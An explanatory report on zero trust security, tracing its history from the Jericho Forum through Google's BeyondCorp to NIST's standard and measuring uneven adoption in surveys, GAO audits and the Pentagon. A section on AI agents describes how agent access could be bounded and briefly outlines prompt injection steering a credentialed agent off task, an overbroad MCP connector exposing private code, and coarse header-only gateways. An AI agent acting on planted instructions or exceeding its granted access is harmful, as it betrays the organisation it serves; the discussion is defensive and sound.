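# What the uneven adoption of zero trust predicts for securing autonomous AI agents

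## What is zero trust, and what is a trust boundary around an AI agent?

Zero trust is a computer security principle under which an organization checks every request for access individually and doesn't trust a person, laptop or program just because it is already inside the network. The idea developed in the 2000s in response to perimeter security, the older model in which a guarded network edge separates trusted insiders from untrusted outsiders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard definition in 2020. The newest candidates for these checks are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions in other software.

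### The guarded edge

Under perimeter security, an organization puts a firewall (a filter for network traffic) between its own machines and the internet. Employees log in once, and a broad range of file servers and databases then accept their connections because those connections come from inside the network. An intruder who gets in, for instance with a stolen password, can therefore connect to the same systems as an employee. Moving from the first compromised system to others is called lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; NIST Special Publication 800-207) describes this movement as "unhindered" once the perimeter is breached, and ranks it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

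The network's edge has also become hard to find. If a payroll clerk works from home and uses software on a cloud company's servers, their traffic may never pass through the office firewall.

*Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025), by the US Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, compares the two models. Both check a user who enters the network, but zero trust also checks each time the user tries to move to another part of it. An intruder who fools the first check therefore stays near the point of entry unless they also fool the next one.

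### NIST's definition

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that defenders treat as compromised. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its current task needs, such as permission to read a record but not change it. "Per-request" means that approval for one system does not carry over to another.

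NIST uses an airport as an example. Passengers go through a security checkpoint into the terminal, where everyone counts as screened. The checkpoint can't apply any further rules to people who are already past it, so NIST calls the whole boarding area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust shrinks that zone by moving the checks closer to whatever needs protecting. In these terms, a trust boundary is a point that a request may cross only after a check, and zero trust replaces the single large boundary of a perimeter network with many small ones.

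The document sets out seven tenets. In shortened form:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same security, wherever on the network it starts.
3. Access comes one session at a time, with the least privilege that will do the job.
4. A changeable policy settles each request, using the requester's identity, the state of the device, and circumstances such as time, place and past behavior.
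5. The organization monitors the condition of all its devices and software, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and can recur while the session lasts.
7. The organization collects what data it can on devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether to allow it. People outside the field often confuse the two, and much of the difficulty with AI agents comes from systems that authenticate them but do too little to limit what they are authorized to do. NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" describes the tenets of zero trust as an ideal and accepts that an organization may not implement all of them in pure form.

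### One payroll record

Suppose an employee in human resources wants to open a warehouse worker's payroll record from a company laptop. Rose and colleagues work through a nearly identical case. Two main components handle the request. The policy decision point decides whether to allow it, and the policy enforcement point then lets it through or blocks it. NIST splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends it to the enforcement point.

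1. The employee clicks on the record. A small program on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator. This program is one half of the enforcement point. The other half is a gateway directly in front of the payroll database, which accepts connections from nothing else.
2. The employee proves who they are. For payroll data the policy would probably demand multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The laptop has to prove its own identity too, since a valid user can be sitting at an infected machine.
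3. The policy engine weighs the request. Its inputs include the employee's role and privileges, the laptop's software version and missing updates, the minimum requirements for touching payroll data, and reports of current attacks.
4. If the verdict is yes, the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open an encrypted connection. Such a credential often takes the form of an access token, a digital pass that lets its holder use a service without logging in again.
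5. The employee reads the record. The connection closes when the work is done, when time runs out, or when a security alert prompts the administrator to cut it off. To open the accounting system next, the employee needs a fresh decision.

The verdict can grant partial access. Some policy engines require every condition on a list to hold, while others calculate a confidence score. A middling score might allow reading the record but not editing it.

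Engines also differ in whether they consider a user's history. In the NIST example, an HR employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and an engine that tracks this can raise an alert when the count passes 100. An engine that judges each request alone would raise no alert, because each request is acceptable by itself. But an engine that uses history must store data on everyone's habits, and if it reacts to every small oddity, it will interrupt staff with too many login prompts. NIST also expects an initial period of "tuning", in which badly configured rules turn away people who should get in.

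The gateway in front of the database also provides segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. A thief who takes over the HR employee's account can't reach the engineering servers but can still reach the payroll records. Rose and colleagues note that an attacker with both an HR employee's credentials and laptop may still get into the employee database. Zero trust is much better at limiting how far a hijacked identity can go than at detecting the hijacking.

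The definition calls for access decisions per request, but the third tenet grants access per session, and the evaluation behind a given transaction may have happened only "sometime recently". The difference hardly matters for a clerk who opens two dozen records a day, but it matters a good deal for software that can make hundreds of requests in one session.

### Principles, not a product

Rose and colleagues call zero trust "a set of guiding principles" and warn that an organization cannot achieve it by replacing its technology wholesale. Many vendors sell parts of it, but no single product provides all of it. For *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's practical guide, Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) worked with 24 collaborators, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cisco, and produced 19 different example systems built from commercial products.

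Organizations implement zero trust differently for practical reasons. Some rely mainly on identity rules, others on segmentation, and others on software that reconfigures the network as access decisions come in. An old database may be unable to communicate with its own gateway, so it shares one with neighboring systems, and users may then see systems they aren't authorized to use. In 2020, NIST expected most organizations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security for an indefinite period.

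This makes "we have adopted zero trust" a nearly meaningless claim, because an organization can own every component and still route half its traffic around them. A more useful measure is enforcement coverage, which is the share of systems, accounts or actions where a rule is actually enforced, rather than only planned or purchased.

### The same task, done by an agent

Now suppose the HR employee instead types an instruction to find out why this warehouse worker's March pay was short and fix it. An AI model without access to other software can only reply with a list of steps for the user to carry out. As Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". An agent carries out the steps itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), defines agents by their capacity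 to make decisions and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

The agent acts through tool calls, which are single actions it requests from other software, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The payroll job might take five: look up the worker's number, read the March record, read the timesheet, change the hours on the record, and email the worker. The model picks each call after receiving the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence written by a programmer. If the timesheet were missing, it might look in the shared drive.

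Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before that, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers had to build a custom connection for every new data source. The protocol's main software kits now get nearly half a billion downloads a month, by the project's own count (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Guidance from the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes the path of a call. The user's application passes the instruction to the model, which writes a structured request. Software called the MCP client turns that request into a protocol message and sends it to an MCP server, which matches it to a tool. The tool does the work, and the result returns along the same path.

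All of this fits within zero trust as NIST framed it. Rose and colleagues included applications and other non-human requesters among the parties that a policy engine must evaluate. But they called authentication "an open issue" for AI and other software agents that help run a network's security. They also worried that such agents might need only a simple key where a human administrator would need MFA.

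### Where the boundaries could go

**Identity.** If the agent uses the HR employee's login, the payroll system cannot tell the two apart, and its records will show that the employee changed the hours. The agent can instead have a non-human identity, an account or credential that belongs to the software. The policy engine can then apply stricter rules to the agent than to the employee, and investigators can later see which of them acted. The record should still show who the agent was acting for, which raises problems of delegation (one party acting with another's authority) that don't arise when the employee changes the hours directly.

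**Credentials.** An agent's access token could cover one worker's record for ten minutes, or the entire payroll database until someone revokes it. MCP relies on OAuth, an established standard for issuing tokens, but the NSA pointed out in May 2026 that MCP makes authorization optional and does not require tokens to expire. In one example from the NSA's guidance, users granted blanket access to a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, so a tool could read private collections of code and publish what it found in public ones.

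An agent that answers pay queries needs to read records and timesheets, but it doesn't need a tool that changes the bank account wages are paid into. If that tool isn't on its list, the agent can't call it. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this limit easier to enforce. According to the MCP project, each request is now self-contained and names the tool in its header, so a gateway can read the name and allow or refuse the call. The gateway then acts as a policy enforcement point. If it reads only headers, its control is coarse, because the details of the call are in the message body. A header naming an "update record" tool would look the same whether the agent was correcting a worker's hours or raising the chief executive's salary.

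**Network access.** The payroll agent has to reach the payroll system and the mail server, and a firewall rule could block every other address. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed such limits for agents on shared supercomputers, with a list of permitted destinations and a cap on how much data may leave. They also identify a gap that arises when an agent's model runs on an outside company's servers. The agent must send that company a steady stream of encrypted text to function, and that text can contain a payroll record.

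The tightest boundary is around each action. Every tool call is checked, including the record, the field and any new value. A request to read the timesheet could pass automatically, while the employee would have to approve a change to the hours. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but developers can leave this out.

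Of the five, the check on each action does the most for the case in which everything else is in order. Li and colleagues argue that verifying identity is necessary for agents but insufficient, since an agent with valid credentials may still stray from its task after reading text that an attacker has planted for it, a trick known as prompt injection. Checking each action is also the most work. Somebody has to write down in advance which actions are acceptable, for software whose appeal is that nobody had to plan its steps. Booth and colleagues put that problem to the public as an open question in February 2026: how does an organization establish least privilege for an agent when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do? In November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still soliciting comments. (The NCCoE is NIST's applied cybersecurity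 center, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the page's current term for AI.)

Organizations that must now set trust boundaries around AI agents have had years to set simpler ones around employees and laptops. They have done so slowly and only in part, often leaving standing exceptions, which are permissions to skip a control that were meant to be temporary but remain in force. Given that record, it is unclear how much they will limit agents' access, and how soon.

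## Why did zero trust take so long to get from idea to standard?

A group of corporate security chiefs published the argument for zero trust in 2005, long before the late 2010s, when security vendors were advertising it heavily and many people think it began. An industry analyst named it in 2010, and Google described a working version in 2014. NIST's standard followed in August 2020, more than sixteen years after the security chiefs first organized.

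Even specialists skip most of this history. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's white paper on zero trust for AI agents, points out that the white paper's history jumps from a 1994 doctoral thesis straight to the NIST standard. The critique goes back to 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made least privilege one of eight design principles. But it goes too far in claiming that perimeter defense stopped being the main corporate strategy over 15 years ago. In *BeyondCorp* (2014), Ward and Beyer, two Google employees, wrote that "virtually every company today" still used firewalls for perimeter defense.

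### The Jericho Forum

In the summer of 2003, some corporate security chiefs began discussing what would happen to firewalls as work moved outside the office. They founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004 at the offices of The Open Group, a standards body, in Reading, England. According to Howells's *World without frontiers*, they wanted to persuade vendors to prepare for "deperimeterisation", their word for the disappearance of a guarded network perimeter.

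The members were mostly customers of the security industry. *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005) set out their case, with contributions from staff at Airbus, Rolls-Royce, BP and Royal Mail, among others. These companies were outsourcing work and sharing sensitive data with suppliers over the public internet, but the security products on sale were designed for an organization that owned all its equipment and had no outside users. Firewalls grew more complex and expensive with each kind of outside access. They were also becoming less effective, because programs now wrapped other kinds of traffic inside ordinary web traffic, which firewalls let through. Bleech proposed moving the controls from the edge of the network to individual systems or, for the most sensitive material, to the data itself through encryption.

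The forum gave itself three to five years to succeed, which meant 2010 at the latest. Bleech acknowledged the obstacles. Many existing standards were ambiguous and hard to test, and companies owned "multiple overlapping, obsolete and conflicting technology that cannot be replaced easily". The forum relied largely on volunteers and could only hope that vendors would build what it described.

The Jericho Forum also condensed its position into a list of "commandments", first issued in 2006. The May 2007 version had eleven. One was that every device must be able to enforce its own security policy on an untrusted network. Another was that login and permission systems must work across organizations, so that a supplier could vouch for its own engineers and the customer wouldn't have to create accounts for them. This is now called federated identity. The forum called the end of the perimeter "inevitable",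 but said firewalls might still provide basic protection.

Many professionals were unconvinced. An analyst at the research firm Securosis later recalled thinking the idea was "silly", because the perimeter was clearly changing but not disappearing, and finding that almost everyone agreed. This view was reasonable for many companies at the time. Even Ward and Beyer, who wanted to abolish the perimeter, granted that it works well enough when all employees work in buildings their employer owns.

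### A name, and an intrusion

In 2003 John Kindervag lost a job for adding firewall rules that restricted outgoing traffic, because the manufacturer didn't suggest that setup, according to IT Brew's *How John Kindervag got the last laugh on zero trust* (2025). By September 2010 he was an analyst at the research firm Forrester, where he introduced the term "zero trust". The title of his report refers to an old saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside.

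Firewalls do little to stop someone with valid passwords, and in *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) built much of the case for zero trust on one such thief, Philip Cummings. Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, so he had its clients' passwords. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports for his partners until 2002, and they stole about 30,000 identities.

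Kindervag drew three rules from such cases. Organizations should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic. A note in the report credits the Jericho Forum with the underlying idea.

But the two proposals differed on where to put security controls. Kindervag thought it unworkable to put monitoring on every application in a large organization, so he wanted to watch the network traffic between them. Bleech had favored protecting the systems and the data themselves, and had warned that a network monitor can't inspect encrypted traffic unless it can decrypt it. Even a security manager who accepted both proposals would not have known what to buy. Kindervag promised that zero trust would ultimately reduce costs, and recommended two free first steps, thinking differently about trust and mentioning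 the concept in future plans. He left the architecture and case studies to later reports.

Google, meanwhile, had a more pressing reason to distrust its own network. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google disclosed that it had detected an attack from China in mid-December 2009, which became known as Operation Aurora. The intruders stole intellectual property from Google and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders apparently got into only two accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but no message text. Google said it had already used what it learned to improve its architecture.

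Aurora probably gave urgency to a project that Google also had everyday reasons to want. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* repeats the usual account, that Aurora led Google to rebuild its network on zero trust lines, and the timing fits. But Ward and Beyer never mention Aurora and say only that "Google's experience" had shown faith in internal networks to be misplaced. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) dates the decisive rethinking to 2011 and begins with staff working from home, on phones and on tablets.

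### How Google removed its trusted network

Under Google's design, which it named BeyondCorp, an employee at a desk in a Google building has no more access than one in a coffee shop. Every internal application sits behind an access proxy, a server on the public internet that passes on only the requests it has approved. The proxy checks the user, the device and the application's own rules on every request. In NIST's later terms, the proxy is the policy enforcement point, and the "access control engine" it consults is the policy decision point.

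Only devices that Google manages may connect, so the company first had to know what it owned, which was hard. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. The sources often had no identifier in common. One system identified a laptop by its asset tag, another by its hard drive's serial number, and a third by its network address. Records also stopped matching when repair staff moved parts between machines or people mistyped numbers. Mismatches in a tiny fraction of records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their tools. Google gave each device a digital certificate as a lasting identity, but it still had to reconcile the records behind the certificate.

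Next came the applications. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, explain that Google built the proxy by extending the servers that already handled its web traffic. Each application then moved in three stages:

1. Staff in the office connect to it directly, and staff elsewhere use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that puts a remote laptop on the office network.
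2. Office staff still connect directly, but everyone outside goes through the proxy.
3. Everyone goes through the proxy, including people in the office.

The proxy worked well for company-wide rules, such as barring poorly maintained laptops from submitting code. It was less suited to deciding whether a particular user could change a particular record, so Google left those decisions to the applications. A gateway that reads only the header of an agent's tool call has a similar limitation.

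Removing direct access could break any program that depended on it, and nobody had a full list of those programs. Google built a second network with the final restrictions already in place and moved devices over when they were ready. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes software on employees' machines that simulated the new network's rules while the machines stayed on the old one. At first it only logged the connections that would have failed. If more than 99.9% of a device's traffic was acceptable over 30 days, the device became a candidate, and above 99.99% the software began blocking the rest. After 30 successful days of blocking, Google could move the device for good. The traffic data also revealed services that had supposedly been shut down but were still running for no clear purpose.

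Some software could not meet the new network's requirements. Computer-aided design programs relied on shared network folders, and other tools needed direct connections to license servers. Google built encrypted tunnels for many of these cases and granted exceptions for others. Osborn and colleagues gave each exception an owner and an expiry date, and software enforced both. If an essential service needed a temporary opening in the new network, its team needed a concrete plan for a compliant replacement. These rules were meant to keep temporary permissions from becoming permanent.

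The exceptions also made it harder to explain why the system had refused somebody. By 2017 the proxy was returning about 12 million "access denied" pages a day, according to *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017). Google built a portal that showed users which condition they had failed and how to fix it. Habits were also slow to change. New employees kept asking for VPN access they didn't need, because they had needed it everywhere else. Google began checking how people used the VPN, and emailed anyone who went 45 days without using a service that required it. They lost access 30 days later unless they used such a service in the meantime.

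The cautious approach was also flawed because new laptops started out on the old, trusted network and people who hadn't moved yet could still create new dependencies on it, as Peck and colleagues acknowledge. Once Google had dealt with the most common problems, it reversed the default, moving whole sites at a time and exempting only people whose jobs required software that still didn't work.

Google's move to BeyondCorp took most of a decade, and most of that time went into preparation. Peck and colleagues report that the system for identifying devices as they joined the network took "years" to deploy, and that several more passed before the device inventory could feed into it. Once Google had put its web applications behind the proxy, an automated process moved over half of all devices within a year. Google was still running its VPN in late 2017, and in 2019 Tishbi and colleagues wrote that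 it had taken several years "just to get most of the basics in place". A Google page from January 2021 described BeyondCorp as drawing on a decade of experience and used daily by "most" employees.

Nearly everything known about BeyondCorp comes from Google's staff, and by 2017 Google was selling a version of the proxy to its cloud customers. The papers describe difficulties openly but include few measurements of security. Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp's share of tech support issues fell from 0.8% early on to 0.3%, but they don't estimate how many intrusions it prevented.

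### Google's advantages

Peck and colleagues report that Google could require every internal service to move behind the proxy, and that service owners who delayed risked losing their users as the old network closed. Few companies have a security team with that much authority over other departments. This gives reason to doubt the paper's claim that any organization can apply these lessons, whatever its size, if it has solid backing from the people involved. Tishbi and colleagues advise winning executive support early and checking regularly that it continues.

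Google also wrote much of the software it was trying to fix. It preferred applications that run in a web browser, which were the easy cases, and Peck and colleagues called this preference "somewhat unique in the industry". Google replaced some shared folders with Google Drive and sent settings to laptops through an extension for its own Chrome browser. A hospital that runs a scanner manufacturer's desktop program can't rewrite it to work with a proxy, so it has to wait for the manufacturer or make an exception for the program.

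Google also had engineers who built the inventory, the traffic simulator and the portal largely from scratch, and the executives who had to approve the expense had just seen intruders steal the company's intellectual property. The theft alone can't have been enough, because the same attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies, and BeyondCorp is the overhaul that became the standard example.

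Google's publications made the model respectable. But in May 2018, more than three years after the first paper, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2018) placed BeyondCorp in its "assess" category, while calling it a viable approach for large enterprises.

### Why everyone else waited

Missing technology is a good explanation for the early years. The Jericho Forum needed identity systems that worked between companies. Network Computing's *Jericho Trumpets At Identity's Walls* (2011) reported that the forum was still drafting principles for them in May 2011, when it released fourteen more. Missing technology is a weaker explanation after that. Google relied heavily on existing standards, including 802.1X, which it used to identify devices on the network and which already appears in Bleech's 2005 paper. Google also avoided the hardest part of the forum's problem, relying on other companies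 to vouch for people, because BeyondCorp covered people in Google's own user database on machines that Google managed. By 2014, other organizations mainly lacked an accurate inventory and a product that joined the pieces together. Some gaps remained in 2020, when the trade publication MeriTalk noted that NIST's standard listed areas still in need of research and standardization.

Old applications caused more of the delay, and their effect lasted longer. Bleech anticipated the problem in 2005. In 2014, Ward and Beyer expected a "long tail" of difficult programs, and Google's engineers were still building workarounds in 2017. Old applications hold back even an organization that is fully convinced of zero trust and has the money for it, and the problem is probably worse for one that buys most of its software.

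Cost also slowed adoption. An organization pays for new tools and retraining up front, and if the project succeeds, the reward is a breach that doesn't happen. Google eased this problem by giving employees a benefit they could see: they could work from anywhere without a VPN. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that the productivity gains alone easily outweighed the project's cost. Security benefits could be visible too. When attackers could exploit a flaw in plug-ins shipped with Chrome, Google wrote one rule that sent outdated browsers to an update page and enforced it across the company within 30 minutes. But an organization can respond that quickly only after most of the migration is done, and before 2020 a company whose staff mostly worked in the office had less to gain from easier remote access. More than ten years after the idea emerged, counting from 2009, Forrester's *A Look Back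 At Zero Trust* reported that many organizations still considered it too hard, slow or expensive.

Vendors get a lot of the blame for the delay, and some of it is misplaced. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* dates the rush to relabel products as zero trust to around 2015, which is too late to explain the first decade. Before then, the industry's influence came through the basic design of firewalls and manufacturers' advice. Kindervag complained that almost every firewall came with one port marked "trusted" and another marked "untrusted", and his former employer wouldn't depart from the manufacturer's advice.

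Relabeling did its damage later, when it let organizations buy something and consider the job finished. Zero trust has no technical specifications to comply with, as NIST's *Architecture and Builds* points out, so no official test could prove them wrong. Kindervag had also, perhaps unwittingly, encouraged buyers to relabel their own projects. His 2010 report suggested that budgets for ordinary security upgrades might be more attractive if they were presented as zero trust. Kindervag, who now works for the security vendor Illumio, has since subtitled an anniversary essay "The Strategy That Refused To Become a Product" (Kindervag, 2025, in *Zero Trust at 15*).

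Finally, nobody outside these organizations could make them adopt zero trust. The Jericho Forum relied on volunteers, Forrester sold advice, and Google's managers had authority only within Google. The standard's history suggests how much official demand matters. NIST began working on zero trust in late 2018 with the Federal CIO Council, a body of US agencies' technology chiefs. It published a first draft in September 2019 and the final text on August 11, 2020, according to its document history (NIST, 2019). Writing the standard took less than two years, so most of the sixteen-year wait came before the work began. Even the final standard was only guidance, and broad federal mandates did not begin until 2021.

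Old applications and the lack of anyone with authority to require the change seem the strongest of these explanations. Both were present from 2004 to 2020, and Google made progress where it could overcome them. Cost made both worse, since replacing a working program is expensive and easy to postpone without a deadline.

### What the pandemic changed

NIST had published two drafts of the standard by February 13, 2020, before most Western offices closed, so COVID-19 did not produce it. But the pandemic gave many employers the problem Google had faced in 2011, with staff working outside the building and a VPN extending the perimeter into their homes. Access without a VPN became useful to companies that had previously had little need for it, which made the benefits of zero trust easier to see. It is hard to say how much the pandemic increased adoption, because federal mandates soon began pushing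 in the same direction.

Remote work created demand for the part of zero trust that helps people connect from outside, but it did not correct device inventories or rewrite old programs. An employer could meet that demand without changing the office network, either by buying more VPN capacity or by putting applications behind a proxy for remote staff and stopping there, at the second of Google's three stages. The proxy would then check every request from employees at home, but an intruder on the office network could still connect to the same applications directly.

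## How much of zero trust is in place, and what held it back?

Company surveys and audits of the US government suggest that most large organizations have started adopting zero trust but few have finished. The government's record deserves more weight because auditors have checked parts of it. In 2021 the government ordered its agencies to plan for zero trust, so its record also tests the idea from the early history that adoption was slow because nobody had the authority to require it.

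### What companies report

The research firm Gartner surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023 and reported in 2024 that 63% of organizations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. The strategy typically covered half or less of an organization's environment and mitigated a quarter or less of its overall risk. If every adopter covered half of its environment, average coverage across all organizations, including non-adopters, would be about 32%.

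A 2026 report that Cybersecurity Insiders produced for the technology company HPE gives a much lower figure. In its survey, 82% of respondents called universal zero trust network access essential, and 17% had fully implemented it. Zero trust network access products connect a user to one approved application instead of the whole network. "Universal" means people in the office go through the same checks as people at home, which was the last of the three stages in Google's migration.

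Both figures can be right, even though one is nearly four times the other. For example, a hospital group may have put its web applications behind a proxy for staff at home in 2020 and done nothing more. It counts toward Gartner's 63% because it has partly implemented a strategy, but it can't count toward HPE's 17% because people inside its buildings still connect directly.

HPE sells networking products, so it benefits from a finding that nearly everyone considers zero trust essential but few have fully implemented it. That doesn't make the 17% wrong. A wide gap is to be expected, because full implementation is a demanding standard and calling zero trust essential requires no work. Security leaders also assessed their own programs in both surveys. Neither survey measures enforcement coverage, because neither tested whether respondents' gateways blocked anyone.

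### Orders, deadlines and a grading scheme

In May 2021 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which gave federal agencies 60 days to write a plan for zero trust that included the migration steps NIST had outlined. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued a memorandum known as M-22-09. It gave agencies until September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet specific goals. Staff had to log in with MFA that resists phishing, in which fake login pages capture passwords and codes. Agencies had to encrypt their internal web traffic. Each also had to make at least one internal system safely usable over the public internet without a VPN, which is BeyondCorp on a very small scale.

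The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a maturity model so that agencies could gauge their progress toward zero trust. It divides the work into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Each pillar has four stages, called traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. For logins, an agency at the traditional stage may still rely on passwords. At the initial stage it uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), though a password can be one of the factors. At the advanced stage the MFA has to resist phishing, and at the optimal stage the agency keeps validating the user throughout the session. An agency can be advanced in identity and traditional in data, so a single overall grade hides differences between pillars.

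The order and the memorandum had some effect. Guidehouse's *A strategic blueprint for zero trust standardization and efficiency* reports "substantial progress" by agencies since 2021, though Guidehouse is a consultancy that sells services to them. The best independent assessment comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

### Five of 22, on paper

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on November 18, compared the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected guidance from OMB and NIST. As of August 2026, five agencies had addressed all of the selected guidance, and GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) identifies the five as the Departments of Veterans Affairs, Labor and Transportation, the General Services Administration, and the Social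 Security Administration.

That headline overstates the finding, because GAO judged agencies' plans by reading documents and interviewing officials. An agency could have strong controls and poor paperwork, or the reverse. The result therefore can't establish that any particular request at the Department of Labor passes through a policy enforcement point, or that requests at the other 17 agencies go unchecked, since GAO says those agencies are still implementing zero trust on their systems.

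A separate 2026 GAO review suggests that agencies with complete zero trust plans can still differ in practice. GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies, including Transportation and Veterans Affairs, which both have complete plans. It made no recommendations to Transportation but told Veterans Affairs to fully implement key security practices. Eight systems are too few to generalize from, and cloud security is only part of zero trust.

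Even so, the gaps in the plans are informative because many concern basic facts. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services (HHS) to finish identifying the actors in their IT environments. This is the first migration step in NIST's standard, which counts both people and the service accounts that software uses as actors. A policy engine can't decide what an account may do if nobody knows the account exists. The executive order had called for plans built on NIST's steps by July 2021, but five years later at least four departments had not completed the first step in their plans.

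The guidance also asked agencies to document the maturity of every high-value asset and high-impact system, the ones whose compromise would do the most harm. Bracken reports that 13 agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all. One of the agencies with gaps was the Department of Homeland Security, the parent department of CISA, which wrote the scheme for grading maturity. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent, received four recommendations, covering the maturity of its systems, its plan for extending zero trust beyond the first systems, who is responsible for what, and the implementation process.

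HHS had no central plan. Its officials told GAO that because the department is large and federated, they use CISA's model to track progress across its many component agencies instead of writing a single plan. This is reasonable, since HHS includes bodies as different as the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration, and a plan written at headquarters might describe none of them accurately. But the same diversity makes it easy for a system to be neglected because two components each assume the other is looking after it. GAO still recommended a department-wide plan. Thirteen of the 17 agencies, including HHS, agreed with GAO's recommendations to them, and the other four took no position.

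### Devices and network controls

Two other GAO reviews come closer to the machinery of enforcement. In December 2023, OMB required agencies to build inventories of certain networked devices, such as building controls, environmental sensors and laboratory equipment. The first inventories were due in September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) gives the position two years after that date, for 22 civilian agencies:

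| What OMB required | Agencies that had done it, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Establish an inventory | 15 of 22 |
| Keep it up to date | 11 of 22 |
| Record all required details of each device | 10 of 22 |
| All three | 7 of 22 |

These devices matter because an intruder can use a forgotten sensor to reach the rest of the network, and many of them can't run the software that zero trust products require on laptops. Google struggled to count even the machines it managed itself, and the ventilation controller in a federal agency's building may belong to the landlord.

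No agency had reported a waiver from the federal security rules for such devices, but seven agencies had no inventory and so couldn't be sure whether any of their devices needed one. Some devices may therefore be exceptions that nobody has recorded, and these can persist because they have no expiry date.

The other review covers a program in which CISA supplies agencies with tools to monitor and protect their networks. Officials from 21 of 23 agencies told GAO they had not fully implemented the program's capabilities for network security and data protection. This is probably the closest thing to a government-wide figure on working controls, but it relies on officials' statements, and "not fully" can mean anything from not started to nearly finished. Seven agencies also said errors in the data were undermining the program's automated reports, so staff had to correct them by hand.

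### The Pentagon's deadline

The Defense Department set itself a harder test, with a numbered list of tasks and a date. Its zero trust strategy of October 21, 2022 identified 152 activities. The department calls the first 91 the "target level", which is its minimum standard, and the other 61 the "advanced level". The list applies to ordinary IT systems. Later lists cover operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment such as pumps and power supplies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) gives the dates as they stood in December 2025:

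| Systems | Level | Number of outcomes | Due by end of fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | Target | 91 | 2027 |
| IT | Advanced | 61 | 2032 |
| Operational technology | Target | 84 | 2030 |
| Operational technology | Advanced | 21 | 2033 |

Defense infrastructure and weapon systems had no dates yet.

In May 2024 the department's cybersecurity chief called the 2027 deadline his "number one project", and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials had said they were on track to meet it. Nine months later the department said it had completed 14% of the target-level activities across its 58 components, which include the military services and support agencies, according to *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025). Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the office that runs the effort, said there were 31 months left.

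The department completed 14% of the work in 28 months, or half a percentage point a month. To complete the remaining 86% in the 31 months before the deadline, it had to work roughly five and a half times as fast, at about 2.8 points a month. At the old pace, it would reach about 30% by the deadline and finish in 2039. If all 58 components must complete all 91 activities, there are 5,278 items, of which the department had finished about 740. It had been completing around 26 a month and now needed to complete nearly 150.

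Assuming a steady pace is probably unfair to the department, though. The components' plans weren't due until October 2023, and measuring from then cuts the required increase to a little over threefold. Google's migration also sped up only after years of preparation, and the percentage reflects that kind of work late or not at all.

*Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance, faces challenges* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that Kipe described the first 14% as the areas where the department could stop an adversary's lateral movement. If so, these early activities may have contributed more to security than their share of the total suggests. But Kipe was drawing on a review of plans that the components had submitted, so the figure appears to rest on their own reports and not on tests.

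The department doesn't seem to have published a newer percentage. Just under ten months remain, and an outsider can't tell whether the pace has risen fivefold, or risen at all. Any single percentage may also overstate the department's progress, since experts cited in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) call zero trust a moving target rather than an end state.

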